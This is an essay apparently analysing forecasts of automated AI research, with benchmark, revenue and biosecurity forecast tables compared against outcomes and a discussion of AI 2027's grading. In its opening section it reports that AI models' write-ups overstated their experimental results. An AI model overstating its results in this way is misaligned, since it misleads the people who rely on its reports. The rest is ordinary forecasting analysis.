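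If AI can make only the easier discoveries, automating research may produce a burst of progress that soon fades. A program that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, however many AI agents work on it.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could make a deeper discovery. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully match it.

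In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tried a broader test. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues had recorded their predictions before the runs. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to persuade that another approach is better.

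Still, the outcome matches what AI researchers told Owen two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), that they expected AI to automate engineering before it could generate good ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness because they cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. FrontierML, a benchmark released in November, instead lets agents design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target on its 25 tasks, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

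### Code, speed-ups and staff reports

Figures from the AI companies suggest much faster automation, such as Amodei's figure of 90% for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that researchers increasingly use AI to write tests and check the code too. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports that Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

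Amdahl's law helps reconcile these figures with the disappointing tests. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the engineer would get about 1.8 times as much done, close to the doubling that respondents reported in METR's survey. The same coding speedup would make the whole job four times as fast, as Anthropic's engineers estimated, only if coding had taken 86% of their time. Extra lines of code may also be less valuable than the ones engineers would have written anyway.

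Anthropic has reported results on research decisions as well as coding. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the company's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing a good next step is part of research judgement, but it's easier than finding a good question and pursuing it for six days.

OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had done the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. Sol chose the settings and chips and ran the training script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, though an OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. This impressive engineering fits the pattern in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

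### How developers define the threshold

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "Critical" threshold for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. OpenAI would reach it with either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace it could sustain for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has separate thresholds for automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation threshold if it can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost, and the acceleration threshold if its use makes AI progress much faster than in the past.

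METR concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to R&D World. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication (METR, 2026). FutureSearch reports that Google said in October that Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither of the company's thresholds.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests may be too small to reveal a model's full ability. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents for up to eight days on eight powerful chips to see whether the agents could speed up the training of a small language model. It says OpenAI's version of this test used one chip for less than a day and Anthropic's used only ordinary processors.

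### Which warning would come first

General capability is the easiest sign to track, because new scores appear soon after each model's release. But although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Sol achieved about seven times as much of the human method's gain as Fable 5 did in Owen and Bye's test. Time horizon estimates have also become less precise. METR's estimate for Sol depended heavily on which attempts it counted, and one version gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Even a perfect measurement of horizon growth would remove almost none of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, because efficiency is usually the tighter limit.

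The rate of progress is closer to what forecasters want to know, but it is a late and ambiguous sign. The index began rising faster in April 2024, at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up researchers much, according to Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum. He suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers were rapidly scaling up new training methods from a low base. Waiting for clearer evidence is risky, because a lab moving at five times the old pace would make 15 months' worth of progress in three months.

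The share of tasks that AI can do is probably the best early sign of the three, since it shows which bottlenecks remain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic has a longer list, with 378 kinds of task weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli couldn't use it because the company has published only the totals.

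A single percentage would still be easy to misread. If AI's share of the work takes no time, raising that share from 50% to 55% increases the maximum speed-up from 2 times to 2.2 times, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases it from 10 times to 20 times. A small rating error therefore matters far more when the share is close to 100%. New tools can also create work for people, such as checking large numbers of AI-generated results, so the list of tasks has to change as research changes.

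Forecasters would learn more from a public list of the tasks that still need people, along with regular tests of open-ended research like those by Kirgis and colleagues. They also need to know how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress exploded in 85% of the cases in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

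## Forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of fully automated AI research, but the dates of many earlier AI forecasts have passed. The results partly support the popular summary that people who extrapolated trends were right about AI's capabilities, while people who expected bottlenecks were right about its effects. The growth of AI companies' revenue is a large exception.

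### Benchmark scores

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave probabilities for AI's scores on three written benchmarks and for the year it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

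The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that continued the current trend or one that assumed no change, so their failure isn't strong evidence for extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules.

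Forecasters did better on benchmarks once there were recent trends to extend. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Starting level | Forecast | Outcome |
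|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
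| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the main miss was on hacking. Some respondents who explained their hacking forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. But the five benchmarks are not independent tests of forecasting skill, because fast AI progress in a given year tends to raise scores on all of them.

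Some respondents also had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, ranked 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. It had reached 174 by November. She also expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would stay below roughly 40. By March, she thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100. In METR's November tests, the best models reached about 40 hours, which is between her two forecasts.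 At the current pace, going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five more months, so she may have overcorrected.

An expert panel made a similar error in the spring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The panel also gave even odds that AI would complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. If the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a third of a 40-hour horizon, or about 8 to 13 hours, AI has probably done so already.

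### Revenue and public concern

The largest miss in the 2025 survey was on revenue, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated. The three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, and it grew 4.8-fold.

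These respondents were among the people most inclined to expect rapid change. The organisers had recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter about AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies later earned.

Cotra's December 2024 forecasts also show the opposite of the popular summary. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but predicted revenue of $17 billion. For December 2026, she expects combined revenue at a yearly rate of $110 billion, which can't be scored until the month ends.

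Some respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political concern within a year. The share of Americans naming technology as the top problem barely rose. But that poll question is a poor measure of attention, because someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name the economy first.

A longer record gives little sign that adoption is harder to predict than research. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting partial hits as half, its 10 predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, and its 16 about research scored 63%. These samples are so small that changing one hit to a miss in the first group would almost remove the difference. The four predictions about investment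 scored only 38%, as did the four about geopolitics.

Most of its misses were about timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That didn't happen by the deadline, but it did later. The delay matters to a government deciding when to have safeguards ready, though a forecaster who cares about the direction of events could still call the prediction a success.

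### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made numerical predictions for many steps on its path to superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, grades it by pace. At a pace of 1, events arrive on schedule, and at 0.5 they take twice as long.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because its authors later lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

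The authors got 65% by averaging the predictions by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Growth in METR's 80% time horizon could be graded in two ways. It was on schedule compared with the authors' model, but ran at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

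Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The second grading dropped older predictions that had pulled the first one down, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had caught up. The largest error was now in the prediction about public attention to AI. The project also counted its prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026 as a miss, but it considered the scenario's account of automated coding in early 2026 accurate.

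They use the pace to adjust their remaining dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months, arriving in mid-2027. They would expect an "automated coder" then, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for code. This adjustment assumes that later steps are delayed at the same rate as earlier ones. A weakest-link forecaster would expect the delay to grow if the remaining steps depend on something that hasn't improved so far, such as research judgement.

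Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a more mixed record. An outside review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rated three of its main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It wrongly predicted that open models would fade.

### Effects in laboratories and the economy

Before anyone knew the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Such advance predictions of AI's practical effects are rare.

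| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | None detected |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. In a separate study, AI made novices about 3.5 times as accurate at answering biology questions on a computer. Forecasters therefore expected much of such gains to carry over to the laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial found no measurable gain, though it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

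The virologists knew most about the practical obstacles but greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. They also expected the smallest relative gain from AI. Knowing the obstacles evidently wasn't enough to predict how many novices would overcome them. There were only 17 virologists, however, so the difference between groups is uncertain.

After seeing the result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They didn't yet know how many of the cloning failures came from bad advice, so 7% may be too low for newer models.

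Forecasters put the chance of a very destructive human-caused outbreak in 2028 at about 0.3%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found laboratory success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus roughly double their estimate of the risk, which suggests that they expect other bottlenecks to remain.

How a forecast is graded also depends on who decides the outcome. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did, and Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the laboratory trial that year found no clear benefit to novices. A forecast that AI would give little practical help would therefore be wrong if graded by OpenAI's rating but roughly right if graded by the trial.

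Economic forecasts mostly cover a decade or more, so early data provide only weak evidence of their accuracy. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured sceptics, because few firms in most sectors were using AI and scientific productivity had not picked up. It suggested watching whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. That now seems to be happening in mathematics, but the field is too small to settle a dispute about the whole economy.

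### What forecasters disagree about now

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of 1.7–2%.

When the survey asked people to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and about 10 million fewer jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights a finding that only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. Most of the variation remained when people assumed the same progress, so better capability forecasts alone would do little to resolve their disagreement.

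Others expect much faster growth. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman extended current trends and discussed growth of 10% a year by 2035. They also said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. That was much closer to the truth than the tournament's forecasts for mathematics, but it is weak evidence about growth because a proof depends so little on the rest of the economy.

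Forecasts of general ability differ by decades. The Institute's panel defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't moves their even-odds date to roughly 2057.

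In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll's side loses if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. The bet uses the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

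At these odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20%. MacAskill's side can therefore think fast growth unlikely and still find the bet attractive, so losing would not prove them wrong. Moll could also win even if his forecast was mistaken. He and Imas called growth above 10% extremely unlikely, so growth of 12% would contradict them, but Moll would still win because growth would be below the bet's 15% threshold.

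The economist Bryan Caplan holds almost exactly the position in the popular summary. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It, he expects to lose an earlier bet about AI to Matthew Barnett, but offers to bet him that explosive growth won't happen. Barnett already has a bet on explosive growth with Ted Sanders, which runs until 2043.

### How few forecasts test either model

The laboratory trial, weak national productivity growth and Hinton's radiology prediction all support the popular summary. Revenue is evidence against it, unless forecasters treat revenue as adoption and count only larger changes, such as faster national growth, as effects. That distinction is reasonable, but they have to make it before they know the outcome.

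People are also hard to sort into the two camps. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

Most scored forecasts give a number without stating a mechanism. Only 33 people in the survey explained their revenue forecasts, and 22 of those explanations were too vague to show even which measure of revenue they meant. Anthropic's well-known forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also vague, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had to make it more precise before judging it about 6% likely.

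Selection probably makes the record look better than it is. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the following five years "frighteningly accurate". But Asterisk reviewed it after he became famous for forecasting, and few people check old essays by unknown authors who were wrong.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of the automated coder is one of the few that states its mechanism clearly. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers, *u* − 1, grows exponentially, where *u* is how many times faster they work with AI. The time needed to reach a target speed *U* is then

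$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

where *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which give 21 months. Using the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported shortens the wait to 13 months, while using 1.2, at the top of the range the Project takes from METR's trial, lengthens it to 33.

Anyone can check this forecast as new measurements of *u* arrive and, if it is wrong, see which assumption failed. No scored forecast from a weakest-link model is as clear. Such a forecast would have to specify which task is the bottleneck for AI companies' programmers and when AI will be able to do it, and include predictions of how much faster the programmers will work before and after that date.
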